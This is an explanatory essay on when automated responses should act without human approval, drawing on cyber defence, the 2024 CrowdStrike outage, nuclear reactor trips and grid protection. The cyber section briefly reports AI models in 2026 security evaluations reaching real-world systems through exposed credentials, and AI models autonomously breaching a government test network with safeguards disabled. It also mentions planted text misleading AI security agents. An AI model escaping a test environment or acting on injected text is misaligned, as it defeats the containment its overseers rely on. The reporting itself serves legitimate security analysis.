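| Response | What it stops | How staff undo it | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | Connections to or from a suspicious address | Remove the block | Customers or partners at that address lose the service |
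| Isolate a machine | Spread from that machine to others | Reconnect it | Whoever depends on the machine has to stop work |
| Suspend an account | Use of a stolen password | Restore access | The account's owner can't log in |

Staff can undo each of these automatic steps in minutes if the alarm turns out to be false. Wiping a machine or deleting files is harder to undo and may destroy evidence, so it makes sense to leave such steps to a person. People then no longer have to approve the first response. Like the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, it stops the situation from getting worse while they decide what to do next.

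Reversible does not mean free, however. An automatic response is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *L* is the loss the response prevents if it is, and *C* is the cost of responding to a false alarm. Suppose a company gets 30 false alarms a month and one real one, so *p* is 1/31, or about 3%. If all the alarms concern laptops, and each wrongful isolation costs $500 of lost work, the false alarms cost $15,000 a month. Preventing one intrusion worth $500,000 easily justifies that. If they all concern the server that runs the company's online shop, and each wrongful isolation costs $200,000 in sales, the false alarms cost $6 million. That is too much even if the real alarm saves $1 million. The company should isolate laptops automatically and have a person check alarms about the server.

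Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has proposed judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's argument that attackers can automate more freely than defenders. Attackers get a clear signal when an attack succeeds and lose little when one fails. Defenders often can't tell whether an action worked, and they act on the live systems they protect. A firewall rule that breaks part of the business can do as much harm as an attack, and the board can hold defenders to account for it. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it.

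The security company e2e-assure, which sells monitoring services, also warns that an AI agent allowed to isolate machines and disable accounts can do real damage if it acts on bad evidence. The evidence may be bad because the model made something up or because an attacker planted misleading text in the data it reads.

### The case for removing human approval

At a security conference in March 2026, Francis deSousa, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said that a human in the loop is too slow for many defences against AI agents. The main evidence was breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to move from the first machine to others. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes him as saying that it had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds. The consultancy EY cites a record of 27 seconds to argue for automated defence. Both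 companies profit when customers buy such defences, and a record is the fastest case rather than the usual one. But when an intrusion does spread that fast, an analyst who needs three minutes to judge an alert can't approve isolating the first machine in time.

Companies that buy security products made similar arguments at the conference. PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, said that the company already responds without human involvement where it has "100% certainty" that a pattern of activity is harmful. No detector is infallible, but a very high *p* justifies automating even disruptive responses. Emma Smith of Vodafone wanted people on the loop instead of in it, because companies already rely least on the controls that depend on human behaviour.

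An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, goes further and argues that human approval slows the response without making it safer if reviewers can't check what a machine proposes. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. As it falls, organisations need to install fixes faster, whereas breakout time determines how fast they must contain an intruder.

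Governments have also recently begun to report more attacks that use AI. At the start of November 2026, officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the number of flaws that software makers were finding, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that attackers had reportedly used one AI hacking tool to compromise the European Commission in October, and that the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

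In incidents during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

The best evidence of what an AI model can do alone comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then built a harder network called Zero Energy. In its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

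Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| OpenAI model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", its threshold for the most dangerous hacking abilities. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

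The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. A security team might have detected the models, since the NCSC finds the AI hacking tools now in use "noisy" and easy to spot.

Zero Energy is better evidence that AI can attack a company cheaply and without human help than that it does so too fast for people to respond. Five hours is plenty of time for a person to step in if something raises the alarm. But at $168 an attempt, an attacker could try 100 companies for about $17,000, and a security team could face many such attacks at once. The team may then get more alerts than its analysts can handle, even if they could respond in time to any single attack. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*,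 describes recent AI-run intrusions as fast, large in scale and low in sophistication, and warns that they could overwhelm organisations without strong operational discipline.

Britain is developing defensive AI agents to prepare for fast cyberattacks. Computer Weekly reports that the agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses "without necessarily needing human intervention". The National Cyber Security Centre is involved in the plan, but Chismon, who works there, has written that such agents aren't yet ready to be relied on, and that nobody has worked out how to make their actions safe enough.

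### Hutchins's reply

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017 by activating a kill switch in its code. In his blog post *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he rejects security vendors' claims that AI has brought attacks to "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

Attacks have been automated since at least 1988, when a student's worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. The Slammer worm followed in 2003, and WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers. A newly connected server with nothing on it will probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. Language models are slower than these worms. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

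Hutchins also thinks that publicity exaggerates how much criminals use AI. Most buy ready-made tools that already work well. Vendors and news sites spent weeks on "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack. He advises relying on established defences that need no AI and prevent even the fastest attacks.

The evidence supports him on speed. Slammer reached most of its victims in minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed hours for a single network. But Slammer could use only one flaw, and Microsoft had released a fix for it months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra found its own route through a network that had many of the recommended defences. The supply of skilled people used to limit how many attacks could be adapted to unfamiliar networks. That limit is weakening, even if each step of the attack is slower than a worm's.

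Hutchins's claim that most attackers had not adopted AI may already be out of date. He made it on 3 September, adding "at least not yet", and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks from that month. But the agency agrees with him about the remedy. It found that the attackers were using no new weaknesses and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Prevention can also work where no response would be fast enough. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes a 2004 simulation in which a worm with a prepared list of targets reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds. Containment that takes two minutes to start would come too late, but a machine without the flaw the worm exploits would be safe.

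Some organisations are always late to install security fixes. The 75,000 machines that Slammer infected all lacked a fix that was already available. During the Code Red outbreak, most of the affected machines stayed vulnerable for 16 days. Moore and colleagues also expected software flaws to remain widespread, so they thought prevention alone was unlikely to be enough. Organisations still need a way to contain the attacks that get through.

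This containment can be automatic without using AI. A fixed rule can isolate a laptop within a second, just as a fixed limit paused the E-mini. Slammer, one of Hutchins's own examples, is among the best evidence for removing human approval from the first step of containment, since nobody could have given it in time, but it doesn't show that an AI model should take that step. A model might recognise attacks that fixed rules miss, but its error rate is also hardest to estimate in those cases. The vendors are therefore right that some responses can't wait for a person, though this alone is no reason to buy an AI product, as Hutchins argues.

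### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Sometimes people learn of a danger before an attack begins. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

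Their staff could make this decision themselves because the time they had to act began with the leak, not with an intrusion. They didn't have to recognise an attack in progress, only to weigh the inconvenience of limiting readers' access against the risk that an intruder could steal data or alter what the sites published. They could restore access as soon as they had installed the fixes.

It is hard to say whether the restrictions were necessary. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Attackers could therefore exploit the flaws, so staying open without the fixes was risky. Many sites may have escaped because they installed the fixes quickly, or because attackers were slower than people feared.

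Website operators can't close their sites for every flaw. The head of the NCSC said in November that the developers of Linux, which many servers run on, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. At more than 30 a day, a site that closed for each one would never be open. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. But that leaves little time to test a fix, and a bad update can crash the computers it should protect, as a faulty security update did around the world in July 2024.

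## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

At 04:09 GMT on Friday 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small file of detection rules to the Windows computers it protects. No attacker was involved, but computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million machines, more than a hundred times as many as the Slammer worm infected in 2003. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a congressional hearing, mentions grounded flights, cancelled operations and disrupted 911 services.

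### Why the file went to everyone at once

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each computer to detect and block attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. One is to release a new version, which goes first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

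The other kind of update, called Rapid Response Content, contains only data and gives the existing sensor new patterns to look for. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike checked these files with a program called the Content Validator and then released them without a staged rollout. Customers had no comparable way to delay them.

CrowdStrike's reason was speed. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that stopping an attack on one customer gives all the others a new defence, which he compared to "community immunity" in public health. If attackers try a new technique on one bank in the morning and another in the afternoon, a new rule must arrive within hours to protect the second bank, so a week of testing would make it too late.

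Treating rules more lightly than code is risky because a bad rule can do more than cause a false alarm or miss an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole computer. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of the sensor, but only with the rule files that exist at the time, so it did not test the version with the file of 19 July, which came later.

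CrowdStrike sent the update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, not to respond to an emergency, so a few hours' delay would have reduced customers' protection very little.

### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect the misuse of named pipes, channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of the new rules listed 21 fields to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

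The mismatch did no harm as long as the sensor did not have to read the last field, the 21st. When a rule has a wildcard in a field, it accepts any value there, so the sensor does not need to read it. Every rule in CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the four rules the company released in March and April, which worked normally.

On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The Content Validator approved them because it relied on the definition, which specified that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20 and read past the end. It used the data there as a memory address, which was invalid, and Windows crashed. A check on the length of the list would have prevented this, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

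CrowdStrike said it had relied on the March test, the Content Validator and the earlier successful releases. None of these had tested a rule that needed the 21st value, although they looked like three separate reasons for confidence. The Patriot operators may have made a similar mistake in 2003 if their batteries' matching reports all came from the same radar interference.

The Stack, a technology news site, criticised CrowdStrike for relying on the validator instead of testing updates on real machines. The criticism seems fair, because the crash did not depend on rare conditions and loading the file on a few ordinary Windows computers with the current sensor would very probably have revealed it. Unlike Knight Capital's deployment in 2012, which missed one server out of eight, CrowdStrike's delivery system worked as intended, but the file it distributed was faulty.

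### Minutes to spread, days to repair

If the 8.5 million machines received the file at an even rate, about 109,000 received it each minute. CrowdStrike's staff protected every computer that came online later by stopping the release, but they could not repair the others in the same way. CrowdStrike's kernel driver loads early during start-up to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. *Microsoft changes Windows in attempt to prevent next CrowdStrike-style catastrophe* explains that many computers therefore crashed before they could download the corrected file.

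GeekWire reported that someone had to start each of these machines in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file. If this takes 15 minutes per machine, including finding the machine, a company with 10,000 crashed computers needs 2,500 hours of work. Split among 20 technicians, that is 125 hours each, or about three working weeks. The work of repairing computers by hand grows in proportion to their number, even though sending a file to 10,000 computers takes hardly more effort than sending it to one.

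CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, three days after the crash. By 29 July, the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

Staff can easily reconnect a laptop that a security program has wrongly isolated, because it still accepts their commands. The faulty CrowdStrike file, however, disabled the computers that staff would normally have used to reverse it. CrowdStrike could still stop distributing the file, but repairing the damage depended on people who could reach each machine.

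The losses were large even though, according to Microsoft, fewer than 1% of Windows machines were affected. CrowdStrike's customers include more than half of the 500 largest American companies, and many of its customers run critical services. The insurer Parametrix, cited at the hearing, estimated losses of $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines, which was seeking damages and so had an interest in a high figure, put its losses from cancelled flights at more than $500 million, according to Fortune (2024). Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the scale partly on the number of organisations that depend on one supplier.

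### Staged release and a smaller role for the kernel

CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages. Each file goes first to a small test group, a step known as a canary release, and then to larger and larger groups of computers, called rings. Between rings the company waits and collects data on crashes, false alarms and performance. If it finds a problem, it withdraws the file from the rings that have it.

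Customers can also choose to be among the first to receive new rules or to schedule them for later, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). A hospital might sensibly wait while others try the file. But if every hospital waits, the early rings will contain no hospital equipment, and a fault that affects only that equipment will reach all the hospitals at once. To catch such faults, the first ring needs a sample of every important kind of machine.

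Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out at the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, adding automatic rollback and moving code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike and Microsoft adopted much the same remedies 17 years later.

Microsoft has since made gradual release a condition of membership in its programme for antivirus companies. The rules took effect in April 2025, and Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) states that members must use deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response procedures. Geller reports in Cybersecurity Dive that the programme has roughly 100 members.

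Microsoft has also given security products a way to work outside the kernel. Its Windows endpoint security platform lets them monitor files, processes and system settings and block harmful activity while running in user mode, like ordinary applications. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), a bug in a product running this way should crash only that product. The computer keeps running, though it may have less protection until the product restarts. A hospital would usually prefer that to having the whole computer crash, but an attacker might try to crash the security product deliberately.

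The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight companies that plan to use it, including Microsoft. Bitdefender and Sophos expected to release their first products by the end of 2026, CrowdStrike in the first quarter of 2027, and the rest by the middle of that year.

Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* that these products will only partly leave the kernel. CrowdStrike describes the new platform as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection, and Microsoft still allows other companies' kernel drivers. As long as a kernel driver reads a vendor's rule files, a bad file can in principle still crash the computer. For now, customers depend more on staged release and better testing than on the platform.

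Repair has also become less manual. Since August 2025 Microsoft has offered quick machine recovery, which can send a fix through a separate recovery system to computers that cannot start Windows normally, so nobody has to visit each machine. At its release, the feature was on by default only in the Home edition of Windows 11. Administrators had to enable it on the Pro and Enterprise editions, which most businesses use, and businesses suffered most in 2024. Another tool, which returns a computer to an earlier working state, reached general Windows 11 users in June 2026, according to *Fixing a broken Windows 11 PC just got easier* (Endicott, 2026).

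### How long a defender should wait

CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis does not specify how long each ring lasts, but suppose a company sends a file to 1% of its customers' computers immediately, to 10% after two hours, to 50% after four hours and to all of them after six. The average computer then waits about 4.8 hours for the file. If CrowdStrike had used this schedule on 19 July and still taken 78 minutes to react, the file would have affected about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

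The delay is worth accepting if

*q* × *D* > *A* × *h*

where *q* is the probability that the file is faulty, *D* is the damage that staging would prevent if it is, *A* is the loss from attacks that the file would prevent per hour, and *h* is the average delay in hours. Suppose one file in 10,000 is faulty and staging would prevent $5 billion of damage. The left side is then $500,000. With an average delay of 4.8 hours, staging is worthwhile unless the new rule would prevent more than about $104,000 of losses an hour across all customers. For a file that only gathers data, *A* is close to zero, and the case for waiting is overwhelming.

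The harm from waiting during an attack depends on how fast it spreads between customers. A rule that people wrote after the outbreak began would come too late against a worm as fast as Slammer, even without staging. Another five hours seldom matter against spies who have been inside a network for months. Staging does the most harm when an attack takes hours to spread. A worm that doubles every 37 minutes, as Code Red did, can grow more than ninefold during a two-hour wait.

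When facing such an attack, a security company can shorten the wait at the first ring without skipping the ring altogether. Crashes like those of 19 July show up quickly, so 15 minutes on a varied sample of machines might be enough to catch them. The system could also halt the release automatically if many computers in the first ring stop reporting, which would take much less time than the 78 minutes people needed. A false halt would only delay the file. A short test would still miss subtler faults, such as a rule that blocks a program businesses use only at the end of the month. The company would have to accept that risk when the attack is serious enough.

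The vendor can also send the rule first to the customers under attack, who have the most to gain from it. Other customers can isolate suspicious machines automatically while they wait. A customer with a spare system for its most important work can risk receiving rules early, because a crash would do it less harm.

Security companies are still under pressure to release updates quickly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that in 2026 Microsoft began to separate updates for the detection and response part of its security product, Defender for Endpoint, from the monthly Windows updates, so that improvements need not wait for the monthly release. More frequent updates create more opportunities for error. A company that sends ten files a day, with one in 10,000 faulty, will send a faulty one about every three years.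 If it releases each file to everyone at once, each faulty file may make all its customers' computers fail at the same time.

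## Automatic shutdown in nuclear reactors

Reactor designers have an easier choice than security companies such as CrowdStrike. The first automatic response to most dangerous faults is to shut the reactor down, and an unnecessary shutdown usually does little harm beyond the loss of electricity. Designers therefore let the machine act first and give people time to think afterwards.

### From a sensor to a falling rod

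A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction, so dropping all the rods into the core stops it within seconds. In an automatic trip, a reactor protection system drops the rods by itself when a measured quantity crosses a set limit.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains a common design in a training text, the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. If the pressure of the cooling water rises too high, the system works as follows:

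1. Four channels measure the pressure separately, each with its own wiring and power supply.
2. In each channel, an electronic switch compares the reading with a limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch. If the reading reaches the limit, the switch turns its output off.
3. Two independent sets of logic circuits count the channels that have switched off. Each set acts when it counts two out of four.
4. Each set then cuts the current to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed, and the breaker opens.
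5. The power that holds up the control rods flows through both breakers in turn. If either one opens, the rods fall into the core.

A loss of current signals danger, so a channel that loses power normally counts as a vote for shutdown. According to the NRC, losing input power is the system's most likely failure, and it leaves the plant in a safe or acceptable condition.

Other limits cover the flow of cooling water, the water level in the steam generators and the reactor's power. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System*, an earlier training text, gives 109% of full power as the main upper limit. At 103%, the system prevents operators from withdrawing the rods further, which may make the trip unnecessary.

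### Why two votes out of four

Requiring more channels to vote for a shutdown makes false shutdowns less likely but missed dangers more likely. Suppose each channel, independently of the others, misses one in 100 real dangers and gives a false signal in one in 100 checks.

| Votes needed | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
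| Two of four | 4 in 1 million | 6 in 10,000 |
| Three of four | 6 in 10,000 | 4 in 1 million |
| Four of four | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |

Requiring two of four channels to vote for a shutdown is better than requiring three, because a missed danger is much worse than a false shutdown. Voting also lets technicians test one channel while the reactor runs. They can set that channel to vote for a shutdown, and a vote from any one of the other three will then shut down the reactor.

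These figures hold only if the channels fail independently. The NRC warns in its guidance for reviewers, *BTP 7-19* (2012), that a software error could defeat all the redundant channels of a digital system at once.

### What operators may block

Operators can shut the reactor down at any time with either of two switches, which work independently of the automatic circuits. They are much less able to prevent a shutdown. During start-up, for example, a lower power limit of 25% applies. Operators may block this limit once power passes 10%, since otherwise the reactor could never reach full power. If power falls below 10% again, the limit returns automatically. Operators can never block the 109% limit or the high-pressure limit.

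Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies this principle to safety systems in general. Under its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), operators should be able to start a safety system but not negate its correct action. If the system fails to work properly, they may step in at once.

Automatic shutdown suits a machine that does little harm by stopping too often. Patriot missile crews had no equally safe option, because holding fire could also lead to deaths. Even shutting down reactors carries some risk, since a sudden loss of power stations can spread a failure through the electricity grid.

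### Thirty minutes to think

During a fault, someone or something may also need to start pumps and open valves. ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. Designers may leave less urgent responses to operators if they can show that the operators will have enough time.

The 30 minutes begin when the control room receives the first indication that a safety system is needed. In the time-budget inequality, ONR allows at least half an hour for noticing, understanding and deciding, even if a crew could do it faster. Suppose a tank supplies cooling water for 50 minutes after the alarm, and operators need 15 minutes to connect another. Designers must assume the operators start after 30 minutes and finish after 45, so the design is acceptable if five minutes is enough margin for error. If the tank lasts only 40 minutes, the designers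 must enlarge it or automate the connection, even if crews in a simulator finish within 25 minutes of the alarm.

ONR chose the 30 minutes to cover the period just after an alarm, when operators are under stress, face many indications at once and are most likely to make mistakes. It acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The International Atomic Energy Agency also gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. ONR accepts shorter times for very simple tasks, such as those of a crane driver who is already handling a load and may need only to stop the crane.

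The American Nuclear Society (ANS) developed a more detailed method. Its standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), helps designers determine whether an operator may take an action or a machine must. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give the times from the 1994 edition, where *n* is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch:

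| Expected frequency at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| Once in 100 to 1 million years | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

The standard allows more time for rarer events, presumably because crews have less practice with them. If a rare fault needs one manipulation within 15 minutes, the designers must automate that manipulation. The times draw on measurements of crews in simulators.

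Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, argue that Korea's uniform assumption that operators will act only after 30 minutes is too cautious. For a break in one small pipe, the American design on which the Korean reactors were modelled assumed that operators would act after 10 minutes. Assuming an extra 20 minutes of leakage makes the calculated accident worse and may force designers to add equipment. But assuming too short a time seems more dangerous, because the plant then depends on people who may not act in time.

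The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out how to calculate and validate time limits. ANS reaffirmed it in 2024.

These times strongly influence design, but not all of them are legally binding. The NRC uses ANSI/ANS-58.8 as guidance. It began considering its own time criteria in 1978. *Item B-17*, its record of the issue, assumes that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands and trained operators under high stress about once in 100. These rates made automation look attractive, but in 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

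The NRC is stricter about replacing automation that already exists. Its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warns plant owners that operator action cannot substitute for automatic protection of safety limits. One of its examples is the Salem plant in New Jersey, which in 1996 changed how operators switched to another source of emergency cooling water. The new procedure assumed they would have 11.3 minutes after a small pipe break. The NRC found too little evidence that this was enough time, partly because the owner's analysis had left out plausible operator errors.

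### Salem: people back up the machine

Early on 25 February 1983, an automatic shutdown failed at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant. The reactor was running at 12% power when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system correctly sent a signal to shut down, but both breakers that should have opened stayed closed. Operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, according to What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* puts the delay at about 30 seconds.

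Investigators then found that both breakers had also failed three days earlier, at 20% power. That time an operator had tripped the reactor within about three seconds, as the NRC records in *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. Staff looked into why the operator had acted but did not notice that the automatic trip had failed, and they restarted the plant.

The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to poor maintenance, which had worn out the part that should open each breaker when the part loses power. The plant had two breakers so that one would still work if the other failed, but both had the same kind of part and were poorly maintained. The manual switches worked because they also powered a second device, the shunt trip coil, which opened the breakers. NRC rules at the time did not require this coil to meet the standards for safety equipment.

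The operators needed less than a minute, although the design rules allow people much longer. They didn't have to find the cause or choose among several responses, because shutting down was safe whatever had gone wrong. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, looked for the cause first. It also helped that the Salem reactor was running at low power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* argues that the same failure at full power could have caused a very serious accident.

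The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine until then. In July 1983 it sent all reactor owners its *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*. Owners of plants with this type of breaker had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip coil as well, because that coil had worked when the operators used it. All owners had to establish the cause of each unplanned shutdown before restarting, test safety equipment after maintenance, and keep the manufacturers' instructions up to date.

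One breaker at Salem had failed on each of two previous occasions, and the NRC had sent owners notices about related problems since 1977. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, traces the argument over failed shutdowns back to the mid-1960s, when the regulator first raised the risk and the industry resisted. In 1984 the NRC adopted a rule requiring plants to have additional protection against such a failure.

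### Three Mile Island: people override the machine

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the automatic systems worked, but operators undid part of what those systems had done. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room misled the operators because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

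About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor. Within a few minutes the operators sharply reduced this flow. Their instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure, and their training had taught them not to let it fill completely. But steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators closed off the leak after more than two hours, too late to prevent about half the core from melting.

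If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would probably have survived. ONR's principle addresses this kind of mistake. Operators should not be able to weaken a working safety system while a protection signal for it is still active. The drawback is that they also cannot stop a safety system that is responding correctly to a false signal.

The operators at Three Mile Island had two hours to restore the flow, but they misunderstood what was happening, so extra time alone would not have been enough. ONR cautions that time is never the only influence on how operators perform, and that displays, procedures and training may matter more. After the accident, US plants adopted emergency procedures based on symptoms, which let operators respond to signs such as inadequate cooling before they know which fault caused them.

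### Fukushima: stopping was not enough

Three reactors were running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. All three shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, so diesel generators started up to power the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment. The fuel in all three reactors eventually melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings.

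Control rods stop the chain reaction, but the radioactive material it leaves behind keeps producing heat. This decay heat is about 6 or 7% of full power immediately after shutdown, 1.5% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. Units 2 and 3 each produced about 2,400 megawatts of heat at full power. An hour after shutdown, each would still have produced about 36 megawatts, enough to heat and boil away about 50 tonnes of water an hour. After a day, each would still have produced enough to boil away about 17 tonnes an hour.

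Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once. Backup systems kept Unit 3 cool for about a day and a half and Unit 2 for about three days, far longer than the 30 minutes in the design rules. But operators needed equipment more than time to think, because they had little electricity, few working instruments and no easy way to pump in water.

Unit 1 had a backup cooling system that could run without pumps, but the loss of battery power triggered a signal to close its valves. The designers had intended this as a fail-safe, to seal the pipes if the leak-detection circuits stopped working. Unlike dropping the control rods when power fails, which makes a reactor safer, closing these valves cut off its cooling.

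A shut-down reactor is therefore in a safe state, one in which people can leave it without causing further harm, only while something keeps removing the heat. After Fukushima, US plants added portable pumps and generators for use when their installed equipment fails. Some newer reactors, such as Westinghouse's AP1000, can cool themselves for 72 hours without pumps, outside power or operator action.

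## Automatic protection in power grids and railways

Railways and power grids both need automatic protection because their faults develop in seconds. A stopped train is safe almost anywhere on the line, so railway engineers can make trains brake automatically whenever there is doubt. Grid operators can safely cut off one line or one district, but not the whole grid. If the whole grid stops, hospitals fall back on generators, traffic lights go dark, and most power stations cannot restart without electricity from elsewhere. Automatic protection on a grid can also spread the failure.

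### Relays and load shedding

When lightning or a tree causes a short circuit on a high-voltage line, the current can rise to many times its normal level. A protective relay, a device that measures current and voltage at the end of the line, then signals a switch to open. The relay and switch together usually take about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to take part in the decision.

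Many relays divide voltage by current:

*Z* = *V* / *I*

In a short circuit the voltage falls and the current rises, so the impedance *Z*, the ratio of voltage to current, drops. The relay disconnects its own line at once if *Z* is very low. Often it also has a higher threshold, below which it acts after a delay, to back up the relays on neighbouring lines.

Suppose the relay's backup setting is 80 ohms, and the line normally carries 1,000 amperes at 200,000 volts, so the impedance *Z* is 200 ohms. If other lines fail, this one might have to carry 2,400 amperes while the voltage falls to 180,000. *Z* is then 75 ohms, which is below the setting, so the relay disconnects the line even though it has no short circuit.

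When a relay disconnects a power line, the power it was carrying shifts immediately to the other lines. If three similar lines are each at 70% of capacity and one trips, the other two rise to 105%. If one of those trips, the last rises to 210%. When that line trips too, the connection is lost, even though each relay protected its own line.

A shortage of generation calls for another kind of protection. The generators on a grid turn in step, at 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When demand exceeds supply they slow down, at an initial rate of

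*r* = *f* × *d* / (2 × *H*)

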